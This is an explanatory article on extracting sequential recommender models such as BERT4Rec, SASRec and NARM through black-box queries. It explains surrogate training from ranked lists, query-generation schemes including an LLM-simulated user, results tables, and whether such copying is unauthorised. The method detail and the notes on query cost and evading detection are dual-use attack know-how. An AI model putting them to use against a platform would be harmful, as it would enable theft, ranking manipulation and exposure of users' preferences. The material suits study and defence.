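# Copying a recommender system through queries: attacks on the original, and when copying is unauthorised

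## Recommenders, queries and surrogate models

A recommender system is software that ranks items, such as films, products or videos, for a particular user. Online shops, streaming services and social networks use recommenders to choose which few of their many thousands of items to show each person. The companies that run these systems usually keep the model and its training data private, but they have to reveal the recommendations to provide the service. Anybody who collects enough of these can train a second model to give similar recommendations.

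### From a history to a list

Most published work on copying concerns sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the ordered list of items the user has already chosen. The order carries information about what the user will choose next. *BERT4Rec* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who buys a Nintendo Switch and soon afterwards buys controllers for it, though they would not normally shop for console accessories.

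The design in Kang and McAuley (2018), *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, shows how a history becomes a list. The software keeps the most recent items in the history (up to 50 or 200, depending on the dataset) and replaces each one with a vector, a row of numbers that the model learned in training. It adds a further vector to mark the item's position. The layers of the network then combine all this into one vector $F$, which represents the user's history so far. To score item $i$, the model takes the inner product of $F$ with that item's own vector $M_i$:

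$$r_i = F \cdot M_i$$

It does this for every item in the catalogue and sorts the scores. The k highest-ranked items make up the top-k list.

For a catalogue of 13,000 games, the model computes 13,000 scores, but the user sees perhaps ten titles in order. An outsider does not see the scores, the model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training) or the training data. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) tests attacks under these conditions. The attacker gets a list of 100 items for each history and has no training data, not even figures on which items are popular. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) also allows only a ranked list without probabilities, but assumes that the attacker can read the titles and categories of all items, which seems fair for a shop or a film service.

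A person with black-box access to a model sees only its outputs. White-box access also includes the parameters and the gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an input or parameter changed slightly. An attacker can use gradients to calculate which additions to a user's history would push a chosen item up the ranking. Without them, the attacker has to guess at additions and check the list after each attempt.

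A black-box attacker may still know something about the target. In their main tests, Yue and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the target's architecture, meaning the general type of network, but they also tested pairs of models with different architectures.

### Copying by query

A query to a sequential recommender is a history of user interactions, real or invented, and the answer is a list of recommended items. In model extraction, a person sends many queries, saves the answers, and uses them to train another model to give the same answers. The deployed recommender is called the target model, and the new model is called the surrogate. Extraction is data-free when the person has none of the target's training data.

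Extraction relies on distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. Distillation is not improper in itself. For example, a company can distil its own large model into a smaller one. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual form, in which the new model learns from the full set of probabilities that the old one assigns to the possible answers. A top-k list gives much less to learn from, so Yue and colleagues needed a training procedure that works from rankings alone.

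Extracting a recommender gives the attacker parameters that differ from the original model's but produce similar lists. Yue and colleagues write of "stealing" weights, but Jagielski and colleagues point out that for many neural networks nobody can recover the exact parameters from inputs and outputs, because different parameters can produce identical behaviour. In a common type of network, for instance, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving the weights leading out of it changes nothing that a user could observe. This difference in parameters is relevant to the legal question of what, if anything, the attacker has taken.

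### Two reasons to copy

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for extracting a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working substitute without paying for the data and development behind the original. In recommendation, the thief might be a rival shop with a similar catalogue. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of unauthorised commercial deployment as a reason for owners to mark their models.

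An attacker may copy a recommender as reconnaissance for a later attack on the target itself. The attacker has the surrogate's parameters, and therefore white-box access to it, even though the target remains a black box. A seller who wants a product to appear in more lists could develop a manipulation on the surrogate, without sending suspicious traffic to the real platform, and then try it there. This is a transfer attack, and its success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target in the respects that the attack exploits.

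These aims call for different kinds of success, which Jagielski and colleagues call accuracy (getting the right answer) and fidelity (giving the same answer as the target, mistakes included). The two differ whenever the target is imperfect. A stricter goal, functional equivalence, requires the copy to match the target on every possible input, and the experiments on recommenders do not come near it.

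### Measuring a copy

To test a recommender, researchers usually hide the last item in each user's history and check where the model ranks it. Recall@10 is the share of users for whom the hidden item appears in the top ten. NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also counts only the top ten, but gives more credit for a higher place. The credit for a hidden item at rank $r$ in the top ten is $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and about 0.29 for tenth.

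Agreement@10 is the share of the surrogate's top ten items that also appear in the target's top ten. Its calculation does not use the hidden item.

Suppose a user's hidden next film is *Alien*, which the target model ranks third and the surrogate ranks first. Both get a Recall@10 of 1, but the target's NDCG@10 is 0.5 and the surrogate's is 1. If only four of the surrogate's ten films are also on the target's list, Agreement@10 is 0.4. For this user, the surrogate is then a poor copy of the target even though it recommends better.

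Yue and colleagues trained a BERT4Rec model (one of three model types described below) on data from the games platform Steam, then copied it twice, using 5,000 invented histories each time. They count each history as one query, although the target returns a list of recommendations after every item in it. They filled the histories with random items in one run, and in the other they picked each next item from the target's recommendations.

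| Model | Recall@10 | NDCG@10 | Agreement@1 | Agreement@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.846 | 0.622 | – | – |
| Surrogate, random histories | 0.838 | 0.609 | 0.199 | 0.490 |
| Surrogate, histories built from the target's lists | 0.793 | 0.585 | 0.708 | 0.667 |

The surrogate from random histories recommends almost as well as the target, but it shares only half of the target's top ten and puts the same item first only about a fifth of the time. The other surrogate recommends less well but matches the target's recommendations more closely. *Sim4Rec*, by Wang, Su and colleagues, reports an even clearer case with another model on the Steam data. After 1,000 random histories, the surrogate's Recall@10 equalled the target's to three decimal places (0.846), while Agreement@10 was 0.587.

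The two measures may diverge so far for two reasons. Yue and colleagues suggest that the surrogate can learn from even random histories what tends to follow a given last click, and that this alone contributes much to a good ranking. The test is also rather easy. To save computation, Yue and colleagues, like Kang and McAuley, ranked the hidden item against only 100 randomly chosen others. A blind guess would score about 0.10 on Recall@10, and the hidden item has to beat only 91 of the others to reach the top 10, which many quite different rankings can achieve.

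Recall and NDCG matter most to a thief, because a rival shop loses nothing if its lists differ from the original's, so long as customers like them. Agreement is a better guide when the copy is meant for reconnaissance. Jagielski and colleagues argue that manipulated inputs developed on a high-fidelity copy work more often on the original, and that a close match also helps with membership inference, which means working out whether a person's data was part of the training set. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in recommenders. When they used surrogates to plan data poisoning, which adds fake users to the training data, surrogates closer to the target produced more effective attacks.

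Agreement between a surrogate and its target is an indirect measure of danger because researchers normally compute it on ordinary histories, whereas an attacker cares about how the target responds to manipulated ones. A surrogate could match the target well on ordinary histories but badly on manipulated ones.

One should not expect a value near 1 either. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study outside recommendation in which the copyist had all the training data and the training settings, and fidelity still peaked at 93.4%. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained surrogate recommenders on a limited sample of the target's real data. With the NARM model, Agreement@10 was 0.60 on beauty products and 0.77 on Steam. By that standard, a surrogate trained on invented histories that reaches 0.67 is a fairly close copy.

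### The models and the data

The experiments repeatedly use three model types. NARM, from Li, Ren and colleagues (2017), *Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation*, is a recurrent network that reads a user's history one item at a time and updates a running summary. Its attention mechanism gives some past items more weight than others. In Li and colleagues' example, a person comparing shirts clicks on a pair of suit trousers by accident. The attention mechanism should let the model discount the trousers and keep recommending shirts.

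SASRec, the Kang and McAuley model whose steps appear above, uses the Transformer. This network design from machine translation relates the items in a sequence directly to one another, without keeping a running summary. At each point in the history, SASRec learns to predict the next item using only the items before it.

BERT4Rec, by Sun and colleagues, is also a Transformer, but it reads the history in both directions. During training, the software hides random items and the model learns to predict them from the items before and after. To make a recommendation, the software adds a blank at the end of the history and the model fills it in. Sun and colleagues reported that BERT4Rec beat SASRec on every dataset they tried. Later papers did not always find this, and *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) attributes the difference partly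 to training time, because BERT4Rec does very well only after long enough training. The three models perform about equally as targets in Yue and colleagues' experiments, with Recall@10 on Steam ranging from 0.846 to 0.850.

The datasets are public. MovieLens-1M holds film ratings, Steam holds video game reviews, and Amazon Beauty holds reviews of beauty products. Researchers ignore the scores and treat each rating or review as a sign that the person chose the item. The resulting "histories" record only what people rated or reviewed, so they are only a stand-in for the clicks and views that a live platform collects.

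| Measure | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Amazon Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,040 | 334,542 | 40,226 |
| Items | 3,416 | 13,046 | 54,542 |
| Average history | 166 | 13 | 9 |
| Sparsity | 95.16% | 99.90% | 99.98% |

These figures come from Yue and colleagues. Other papers clean the data differently. Sun and colleagues, for example, count 281,428 Steam users. Sparsity is the share of possible user-item pairs with no record in the data. The average MovieLens user rated about 5% of the films, while the average Beauty user reviewed nine products out of more than 54,000.

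When Yue and colleagues extracted SASRec with histories built from the target's own lists, the copy was least accurate on Beauty, where Agreement@10 was 0.357, compared with 0.662 on MovieLens-1M and 0.702 on Steam. Sparsity cannot fully explain the difference, because Steam is nearly as sparse as Beauty and gave the closest copy. Beauty also has about four times as many items as Steam, which probably makes matching lists harder.

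Like sequential recommenders, those that work from a network of links between users and items can be copied. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) extract them in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, and warn that a copy may expose users' preferences as well as the owner's methods.

### When is a copy unauthorised?

A surrogate of a deployed recommender raises the factual questions of how much it helps someone manipulate the original or extract private information from it, and whether results on datasets like these hold for live platforms. It also raises the legal and ethical question of when copying a deployed recommender through queries becomes unauthorised.

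The technical literature uses "unauthorised" without settling what it covers. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, apply it both to replicating a model and to deploying the replica. The word can refer to access, meaning whether the person had permission to send those queries, in that number and by those means. It can refer to what was taken, if somebody owns the ranking behaviour or the data behind it. It can also refer to use, since an auditor looking for bias and a competitor opening a rival shop may hold the same surrogate. Permission on one point does not settle the others, so a researcher whom a platform has invited to query its recommender may still have no right to sell the copy.

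## How a surrogate is trained from ranked lists

Most later work on copying sequential recommenders builds on the method Yue and colleagues published in 2021. Other researchers had already copied image and text classifiers through queries, but Yue and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to copy a recommender this way. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits them with pioneering the data-free approach, and Zhao and colleagues reuse the 2021 training formula unchanged.

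Yue and colleagues wanted close copies of recommender systems mainly to manipulate the originals. They invented user histories, sent them as queries, and trained a surrogate on the ranked lists the systems returned.

### Inventing the histories

Someone copying a recommender without any of its training data has to make up the histories used in the queries. Yue and colleagues compared two ways to do this. In the random scheme, a program picks each item independently, with every item in the catalogue equally likely. A random Steam history might list a zombie shooter, a chess program and then a farming game, an order a real player would be unlikely to follow. Random strings of words had been enough to copy some language models, so this was a natural baseline.

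The other scheme is autoregressive, meaning that each item after the first is chosen from the target's response to the items before it. The program draws one random item, say a racing game, and submits it as a history of length one. The target returns 100 games. The program picks one, adds it to the history and submits the longer history to get a new list. It repeats this until the history reaches a set length, which was 200 items for MovieLens-1M and 50 for Steam and Amazon Beauty.

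The idea comes from language models, which produce plausible text by predicting one word at a time and using each one as context for the next. A sequential recommender has learned from real histories which items tend to follow others, so a history built from its own lists should roughly resemble its training data. Always taking the top item would produce a narrow set of histories, so the program samples from the whole list. Yue and colleagues also tried favouring items near the top, which worked about as well as giving all 100 items the same chance.

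They also argue, without measuring it, that autoregressive histories are hard to detect because they resemble normal browsing. I would not rely on this, because the average Beauty user has nine items in their history while every generated history has 50, and few real shoppers are as likely to choose the 90th suggestion as the first.

### The ranking loss

Each history yields many training examples. The program turns a history of 200 items into 199 sequences, ending after the second item, the third and so on, and pairs each with the list the target returned at that point.

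Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the surrogate's output is from the target's. The training software adjusts the surrogate's parameters step by step to lower this number. A ranked list contains no probabilities to compare, so Yue and colleagues base the loss on the scores the surrogate gives to the items on the target's list.

Suppose the target's list has $k$ items, and let $s_i$ be the surrogate's score for the item in position $i$. The program also draws $k$ random items from the catalogue, called negatives, and $n_i$ is the surrogate's score for the $i$-th of these. The loss is

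$$L = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\; s_{i+1}-s_i+\lambda_1) \;+\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\; n_i-s_i+\lambda_2)$$

The left sum, the order term, trains the surrogate to arrange the list correctly. It compares neighbours on the list, and a pair adds nothing to the loss if the higher item outscores the lower one by at least the margin $\lambda_1$. The right sum, the negatives term, trains the surrogate to put the right items on the list. It compares each listed item with one random item, and a pair adds nothing if the listed item outscores the random one by at least $\lambda_2$.

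In a short example, the target returns the list A, B, C. The surrogate scores these items 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0, and it scores the negatives 0.2, 1.6 and 0.5. The margins are $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1.0$, the values Yue and colleagues used for the Steam dataset.

| Comparison | Calculation | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | max(0, 2.4 − 2.0 + 0.5) | 0.9 |
| B above C | max(0, 1.0 − 2.4 + 0.5) | 0 |
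| **Order term** | (0.9 + 0) / 2 | **0.45** |
| A against its negative | max(0, 0.2 − 2.0 + 1.0) | 0 |
| B against its negative | max(0, 1.6 − 2.4 + 1.0) | 0.2 |
| C against its negative | max(0, 0.5 − 1.0 + 1.0) | 0.5 |
| **Negatives term** | (0 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 | **0.23** |
| **Total** | | **0.68** |

The surrogate ranks A and B in the wrong order, and that mistake accounts for the whole order term. B and C outscore their negatives, but by less than 1.0, so they still add to the loss.

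The training software then calculates how much the loss would change with a small change in each score (the slope). Raising A or C would lower the loss, as would lowering the negatives paired with B and C. Lowering B would reduce the order term but increase the negatives term. The order term has the larger effect here, so B should come down slightly. If the software could move the scores directly, a step of 0.3 times each slope would take A to 2.15, B to 2.35, C to 1.10 and the two negatives to 1.50 and 0.40, reducing the loss from 0.68 to 0.50. B's lead over A would shrink from 0.4 to 0.2, and further steps would reverse their order. In practice, the software changes the parameters that produce the scores, so a correction for one history also shifts the scores for others.

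In the example, the surrogate also scores one negative at 1.6 and C at 1.0, so it would recommend an item that is not on the target's list before one that is. The loss never compares these two directly, because it compares each negative with only one listed item. Training still narrows the difference, since it lowers that negative's score and raises C's.

The copyist has to guess the margins, because a ranked list does not show how far apart the target's scores are. Two neighbouring items may be almost tied, but the loss still pushes their scores apart. For a list of 100 items and a margin of 0.5, the loss reaches zero only if the surrogate scores the top item at least 49.5 above the last. A surrogate can therefore reproduce the target's order without reproducing the gaps between its scores, which matters to an attacker who plans to use the surrogate's scores and gradients.

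Another objection is that the order term gives every neighbouring pair the same weight. It penalises swapping items 99 and 100 as much as swapping items 1 and 2, though few users look at the bottom of a long list. Zhang and colleagues kept the original loss and added a term that gives more weight to the top positions. On MovieLens-1M, Agreement@10 rose from 0.747 to 0.757 for NARM and from 0.581 to 0.631 for BERT4Rec. These gains are fairly small, so the original loss seems to capture most of the useful information in a ranked list.

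### Results with 5,000 histories

Yue and colleagues generated 5,000 histories for each experiment and gave the surrogate the same architecture as the target. Agreement@10 came out as follows.

| Model | MovieLens-1M, random | MovieLens-1M, autoregressive | Steam, random | Steam, autoregressive | Beauty, random | Beauty, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.605 | 0.747 | 0.642 | 0.722 | 0.511 | 0.425 |
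| SASRec | 0.516 | 0.662 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.213 | 0.357 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.488 | 0.593 | 0.490 | 0.667 | 0.043 | 0.291 |

The average is 0.574 for autoregressive histories and 0.452 for random ones. The closest copy, NARM on MovieLens-1M, shared on average about seven and a half of its top ten films with the target.

Across all the runs, the surrogates reached on average about 94.5% of the targets' Recall@10, and those trained on random and autoregressive histories were within half a percentage point of each other. Some results on Beauty were weaker. The NARM surrogate trained on autoregressive histories scored 0.380 there against the target's 0.518, or 73%.

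The 94.5% is also inflated, because the test ranks the hidden item against only 100 random others. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) calculates that an item ranked 1,490th in a catalogue of 10,000 still has more than a 90% chance of reaching the top 20 against 100 random items. By the same arithmetic, a Steam game ranked 780th out of 13,046 would reach the top ten about nine times in ten. A surrogate can therefore match the target's Recall@10 while ranking the right game hundreds of places below anything a customer would see.

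It is less clear whether the same shortcut affects Agreement@10. Yue and colleagues' description can be read as applying the 101-item test to both measures. Two unrelated rankings would then share about one of their top ten items by chance, scoring 0.10. BERT4Rec's score of 0.043 on Beauty is well below that, so Yue and colleagues probably compared lists from the full catalogue. In that case, chance agreement would be close to zero, and 0.574 would be a strong result.

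### What a budget of 5,000 means

The budget is the number of histories, and each history yields many lists. On MovieLens-1M, 5,000 histories of 200 items could yield up to a million lists of 100 films. On Steam and Beauty, where histories have 50 items, the same number of histories could yield up to 250,000 lists.

MovieLens-1M also has about a million ratings, so the copyist, who starts with no training data, ends up with about as many ranked lists as the target had ratings to learn from. The ratio is lower for Beauty, which has about 354,000 recorded interactions, and for Steam, which has about 4.2 million.

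The number of lists is the relevant count for a copyist who pays by the request or wants to avoid notice. An online shop typically updates its suggestions after each click. At one list per second, a million lists would take nearly twelve days over a single connection. The copyist can run many histories in parallel, but must request the lists for one autoregressive history in sequence, because each choice depends on the list before it. With random histories, the copyist can request all the lists at once, because the histories can be written in advance.

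The researchers did not face these costs because they queried their own models. In the published code, *RecSys Extraction Attack* by Yue, He and colleagues, the user trains the target model, distils the surrogate from it, and then runs the attacks. Later papers also count one invented history as one query, including *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Liu, 2024). This shared unit allows the papers to be compared, but a reader who takes "5,000 queries" to mean 5,000 requests will underestimate the traffic by a factor of 50 to 200.

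### Where random histories do better

Yue and colleagues conclude that autoregressive histories bring the surrogate closer to the target on all datasets. That holds for the averages, but not for NARM on Beauty, where random histories gave an Agreement@10 of 0.511 and autoregressive ones 0.425. This one exception in nine could be noise, but two other teams have rerun the experiment with 5,000 histories and lists of 100. The table gives Agreement@10 on Beauty, with the random figure first.

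| Model | Yue and colleagues | Zhang and Liu | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.511 / 0.425 | 0.501 / 0.410 | 0.626 / 0.321 |
| SASRec | 0.213 / 0.357 | 0.211 / 0.361 | 0.641 / 0.597 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.043 / 0.291 | 0.051 / 0.285 | 0.701 / 0.244 |

Zhang and Liu got almost the same numbers as the original study, including the reversal for NARM. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, random histories did better than autoregressive ones with all three models. They also did better with BERT4Rec on a dataset of Amazon video game reviews, by 0.564 to 0.467, but autoregressive histories did better on Steam.

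The BERT4Rec row is hard to explain. Random histories produced a nearly useless copy in two papers and a close one in the third, although all three used the same dataset, loss and number of histories. The targets differed (the SASRec target in Zhao and colleagues has an NDCG@10 of 0.256, against 0.344 in the original), but that seems too small a difference to explain the jump from 0.05 to 0.70. This unexplained jump is a reason to be cautious about any single figure for Beauty.

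Zhao and colleagues suggest that random histories might work better because of what they call exposure bias. Apart from its opening item, an autoregressive history can contain only items that the target recommends, and a recommender shows some items constantly and others almost never. When they tracked the lists for NARM on Beauty, hardly any new products appeared after 50 rounds. Random histories can include any product. With 5,000 histories of 50 items, the program makes 250,000 draws from 54,542 products, which is four or five draws per product and leaves out only about 1% of them. In *Sim4Rec*, Wang and colleagues found that autoregressive histories also contain too many popular items and often repeat the same item.

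This complicates the claim that autoregressive histories look much more like real data. Zhao and colleagues measured how far their own improved histories diverged from real ones, compared with autoregressive and random histories. In the frequency of single items, their histories diverged 65% less than autoregressive ones but only 11% less than random ones, which suggests that the random histories were closer to the real data. For pairs of consecutive items, the margins were 5% and 16%, which suggests that the autoregressive histories were closer. The autoregressive scheme seems to capture which items follow one another but distort how often each item appears. In a catalogue as large as Beauty's, that distortion may outweigh the benefit of the sequence information.

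### Sparse data, smaller budgets and the wrong architecture

To test whether sparse data makes a target harder to copy, Yue and colleagues removed users and items with few interactions from Beauty and trained new targets on what remained. When they raised the minimum from five interactions to eight, Agreement@10 rose from 0.559 to 0.690 for NARM, from 0.651 to 0.791 for SASRec and from 0.561 to 0.717 for BERT4Rec. They conclude that denser data produces closer copies. But the filter also removes items, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of denser data and a smaller catalogue.

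Yue and colleagues report that increasing the budget brings rapid gains at first and only marginal ones beyond a certain point. *Sim4Rec* gives an idea of where that point lies, because Wang and colleagues tested the same autoregressive method with only 1,000 histories.

| Target and surrogate | Dataset | 1,000 histories | 5,000 histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | MovieLens-1M | 0.689 | 0.747 |
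| NARM | Steam | 0.611 | 0.722 |
| NARM | Beauty | 0.364 | 0.425 |
| SASRec | MovieLens-1M | 0.502 | 0.662 |
| SASRec | Steam | 0.502 | 0.702 |
| SASRec | Beauty | 0.125 | 0.357 |

The two columns come from different teams, so small differences between them mean little. Still, with a fifth of the histories, NARM's Agreement@10 stayed at 84% or more of its full value, while SASRec's on Beauty fell to about a third. Someone copying these models could therefore stop early with NARM but not with SASRec.

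The length of the list also matters, because longer lists carry more information. Zhao and colleagues varied the length from 10 to 200 with NARM on Beauty, and their surrogates improved as the lists grew. Zhang and Liu found that their version of the attack still worked with lists of 50. Both teams tested their own refinements of the original method, which would probably respond in the same way because it depends on the same lists.

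A copyist may also not know the target's architecture. Yue and colleagues paired each type of surrogate with each type of target and found that NARM made the best surrogate overall, with an average Agreement@10 of 0.597, followed by SASRec with 0.548 and BERT4Rec with 0.471. When the surrogate and target shared an architecture, the corresponding averages were 0.631, 0.574 and 0.517, so a wrong guess seems to reduce agreement only a little at this budget.

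The results are weaker at 1,000 histories. When Wang and colleagues used NARM to copy SASRec, Agreement@10 was 0.354 on MovieLens-1M, 0.187 on Steam and 0.075 on Beauty, compared with 0.502, 0.502 and 0.125 for a SASRec surrogate. Zhao and colleagues also got their best copies when the surrogate had the same architecture as the original. NARM may be a good default for someone who can make many queries, but the evidence does not support using it in every case.

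### Copying with some of the target's data

*Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) considers a copyist who has some real data and can send only a few queries. The copyist holds 10% of the target's training data, perhaps from a public dataset or hijacked accounts, and may also have records of other people choosing among the same items, as a competitor would. The main targets are older, non-sequential recommenders such as BPR, which learns one vector for each user. The surrogate first learns from the real records, then adds item vectors learned from the other people's records, and finally trains on the target's lists of 50 items. Its loss, like the 2021 one, has an order part and a negatives part. With BPR on MovieLens-1M, the target data alone gave an agreement of 0.499 over the whole list. Adding queries raised this only to 0.511, adding the other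 people's records raised it to 0.628, and using everything gave 0.651. On Steam, where histories are shorter, queries helped much more, raising agreement from 0.777 to 0.928. Zhu and colleagues also tried the 2021 method on SASRec with MovieLens-1M. It reached only 0.062 with 20 times as many queries as their own attack and 0.490 with 25 times as many, while their own attack reached 0.617. The comparison favours a copyist who already has data, and one who hijacked accounts to get it did something wrong before sending any query. On the LightGCN recommender, the data-free, graph-based method of Wang and colleagues did 17.4% better than the version of this attack that uses target data and queries, so real data may not be essential for these targets either.

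## Choosing better queries with simulated users

The autoregressive scheme of Yue and colleagues produces too many popular items because of a feedback loop. Popular items appear on many lists, so the program often picks them, and the recommender then bases its next list on a history full of popular items. In the *Sim4Rec* experiments, Wang and colleagues found that some histories consisted almost entirely of one repeated item.

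Most later methods look for a compromise between these histories and random ones, and several do so by simulating a user more carefully.

### Penalties on popular and repeated items

Sim4Rec still builds histories from the target's lists, but it changes the odds of picking each item. The program counts how often each listed item has already appeared in the invented histories. If that count $f$ is below three, the item gets a weight of $1/(f+1)$. Items with a count of three or more get a lower weight from a second formula. The program then halves the weight of any item that is already in the current history.

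Suppose a list has three games. One has never appeared before, one has appeared once in another history, and one has appeared twice, including once in this history. Their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/6, so the program picks them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Under the 2021 scheme each would have had a one-in-three chance.

Wang and colleagues then train a small recurrent network, the generator, on these histories until it can produce similar ones.

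### Rewarding disagreement

The copyist learns little from a query if the surrogate already gives the same answer as the target. Sim4Rec therefore has a second stage that searches for histories on which the two models disagree. The generator produces a batch of histories, and both models rank items for each one. Training then adjusts the surrogate to reduce the disagreement and the generator to increase it. Because a history is a series of separate items, Sim4Rec cannot calculate how a slight change in it would affect the disagreement. It therefore trains the generator with reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they led to a high reward. The reward here is the disagreement on the finished history. Each round of training also includes older histories so that the surrogate does not lose what it learned earlier.

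To measure disagreement, Wang and colleagues ask how probable the target's list is according to the surrogate's scores. If $s_k$ is the surrogate's score for the item in position $k$ of the target's list, and $n_j$ is its score for the $j$-th randomly drawn negative, the probability is

$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}e^{s_i}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{n_j}}$$

The loss is $-\log p$. Each factor of $p$ is the chance that the item in position $k$ ranks above everything below it on the list and all the negatives. In the earlier example, the target's list was A, B, C, the surrogate scored these 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0, and the negatives scored 0.2, 1.6 and 0.5. The factors are 0.26, 0.51 and 0.26, so $p$ is about 0.034 and the loss is 3.4. C's factor is low mainly because one negative outscores it, and the 2021 loss never compared C with that negative directly.

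The table below shows Agreement@10 with a budget of 1,000 histories. Each cell lists the 2021 method first and Sim4Rec second.

| Target | Surrogate | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | NARM | 0.689 / 0.710 | 0.611 / 0.642 | 0.364 / 0.398 |
| NARM | SASRec | 0.549 / 0.585 | 0.512 / 0.561 | 0.334 / 0.369 |
| SASRec | SASRec | 0.502 / 0.723 | 0.502 / 0.645 | 0.125 / 0.242 |
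| SASRec | NARM | 0.354 / 0.644 | 0.187 / 0.579 | 0.075 / 0.192 |

The gain averages 0.21 when the target is SASRec and 0.03 when it is NARM. Part of the SASRec gain comes from needing fewer histories, because the 2021 method catches up when given more. Sim4Rec's copy of SASRec is closer to its target than Yue and colleagues' 5,000-history copy on MovieLens-1M, but not on Steam or Beauty.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the disagreement stage, the SASRec copy on MovieLens-1M still reached 0.667. Without the generator's initial training on penalised histories, it reached only 0.529, barely better than the 2021 method. The initial training mattered more in eleven of the twelve combinations in the table, all except the NARM copy of NARM on Beauty. On average, agreement fell by 0.065 without the disagreement stage and by 0.147 without the initial training.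 The penalties therefore seem to matter more than the search for disagreement, which is not surprising because a budget of 1,000 allows fewer than eight new batches of 128 histories.

The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues do not say whether the penalised histories, which also need lists from the target, count towards the 1,000. They also did not test their new loss on the old autoregressive histories, so some of the gain may come from the loss rather than the queries.

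### A language model as the user

In LLM4MEA, Zhao and colleagues use a language model to choose items. The program sends GPT-4o-mini the titles on the target's list, a short record of the simulated user's history and a description of that user's tastes, and asks it to choose as the user would.

The record comes from Zhao and colleagues' memory compression module. If the history is longer than a set size, the module keeps the items at the beginning and end and drops the middle. With room for ten items, it would keep the first five and the last five. The idea comes from psychology experiments showing that people remember the start and end of a sequence best. Dropping the middle also keeps the prompts short.

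Once the history reaches a set length, the preference stabilisation module has the language model summarise the simulated user's tastes, and the program includes that summary in every later prompt. For example, a simulated shopper who begins with sunscreen and unscented moisturiser might get a summary about sensitive skin. Without this step, a few odd early choices could lead the history further and further from any consistent taste.

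LLM4MEA also corrects for position bias and exposure bias. When Zhao and colleagues showed the language model 100 unrelated beauty products, 70% of its choices came from the first 30 positions, so the program shuffles each list before sending it. This raised Agreement@10 by about 4% on average. To correct for exposure bias, the program adds random histories until its expected coverage of the catalogue reaches 90%, which raised agreement by about 27%.

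More of LLM4MEA's querying is random than its name suggests. Covering 90% of a catalogue of $n$ items takes about $2.3n$ random draws, or roughly 125,600 for Beauty. If histories have 50 items, as in the 2021 tests, that is about 2,500 histories, half the budget of 5,000. Steam has a smaller catalogue and takes only about 600 histories.

The table gives Agreement@10 with 5,000 histories and no real data. "Games" means the Amazon video game reviews. Each cell gives the scores for random histories, the 2021 method and LLM4MEA, in that order.

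| Model | Beauty | Games | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.626 / 0.321 / 0.639 | 0.576 / 0.607 / 0.673 | 0.690 / 0.748 / 0.781 |
| SASRec | 0.641 / 0.597 / 0.720 | 0.542 / 0.608 / 0.712 | 0.720 / 0.763 / 0.807 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.701 / 0.244 / 0.674 | 0.564 / 0.467 / 0.512 | 0.584 / 0.729 / 0.754 |

Zhao and colleagues report that LLM4MEA improves agreement by 37.7% on average over the 2021 method. Most of this average comes from two results on Beauty, 99% for NARM and 176% for BERT4Rec, and in both cases plain random histories closed nearly all of the gap between the two methods. The other seven improvements average about 10%. On Steam, the densest of the three datasets, the improvements range from 3% to 6%.

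Random histories also beat LLM4MEA for BERT4Rec on Beauty and Games. On average, LLM4MEA gains only about 0.03 over the better simple method in each cell. But a copyist doesn't know in advance which simple method will work. LLM4MEA was the best or close to the best in every cell except BERT4Rec on Games, so its consistency is probably worth more than its average gain.

The choice of language model made little difference when copying NARM on Beauty. The copy's Agreement@10 was 0.639 with GPT-4o-mini and between 0.603 and 0.634 with three small open models. Two of those three scored slightly below random histories, which reached 0.626. On this dataset, at least, the language model's choices add very little.

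The method is also cheap. Copying NARM on Beauty used 102 million tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), took under two hours and cost $7.69. That price assumes the language model picks five items from each list; picking one at a time would cost about $38. Picking five also means a history needs only a fifth as many lists, which helps a copyist avoid notice but leaves fewer lists for training the surrogate. These prices exclude the cost of querying the target, which could be the larger obstacle on a live platform.

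### A little real data

In 2024, Zhang and Liu had already tried mixing listed and random items, for a copyist who holds 10% or less of the target's real data. They used the real histories to guide how the program invented new ones, not to train the surrogate. For each point in a real history, they checked whether the person's next item was on the target's list. Where it was, a sampler learned which listed item a user would pick. A second component learned to predict whether the next item would come from the list. When it predicted that the item would not, the program drew one from the whole catalogue.

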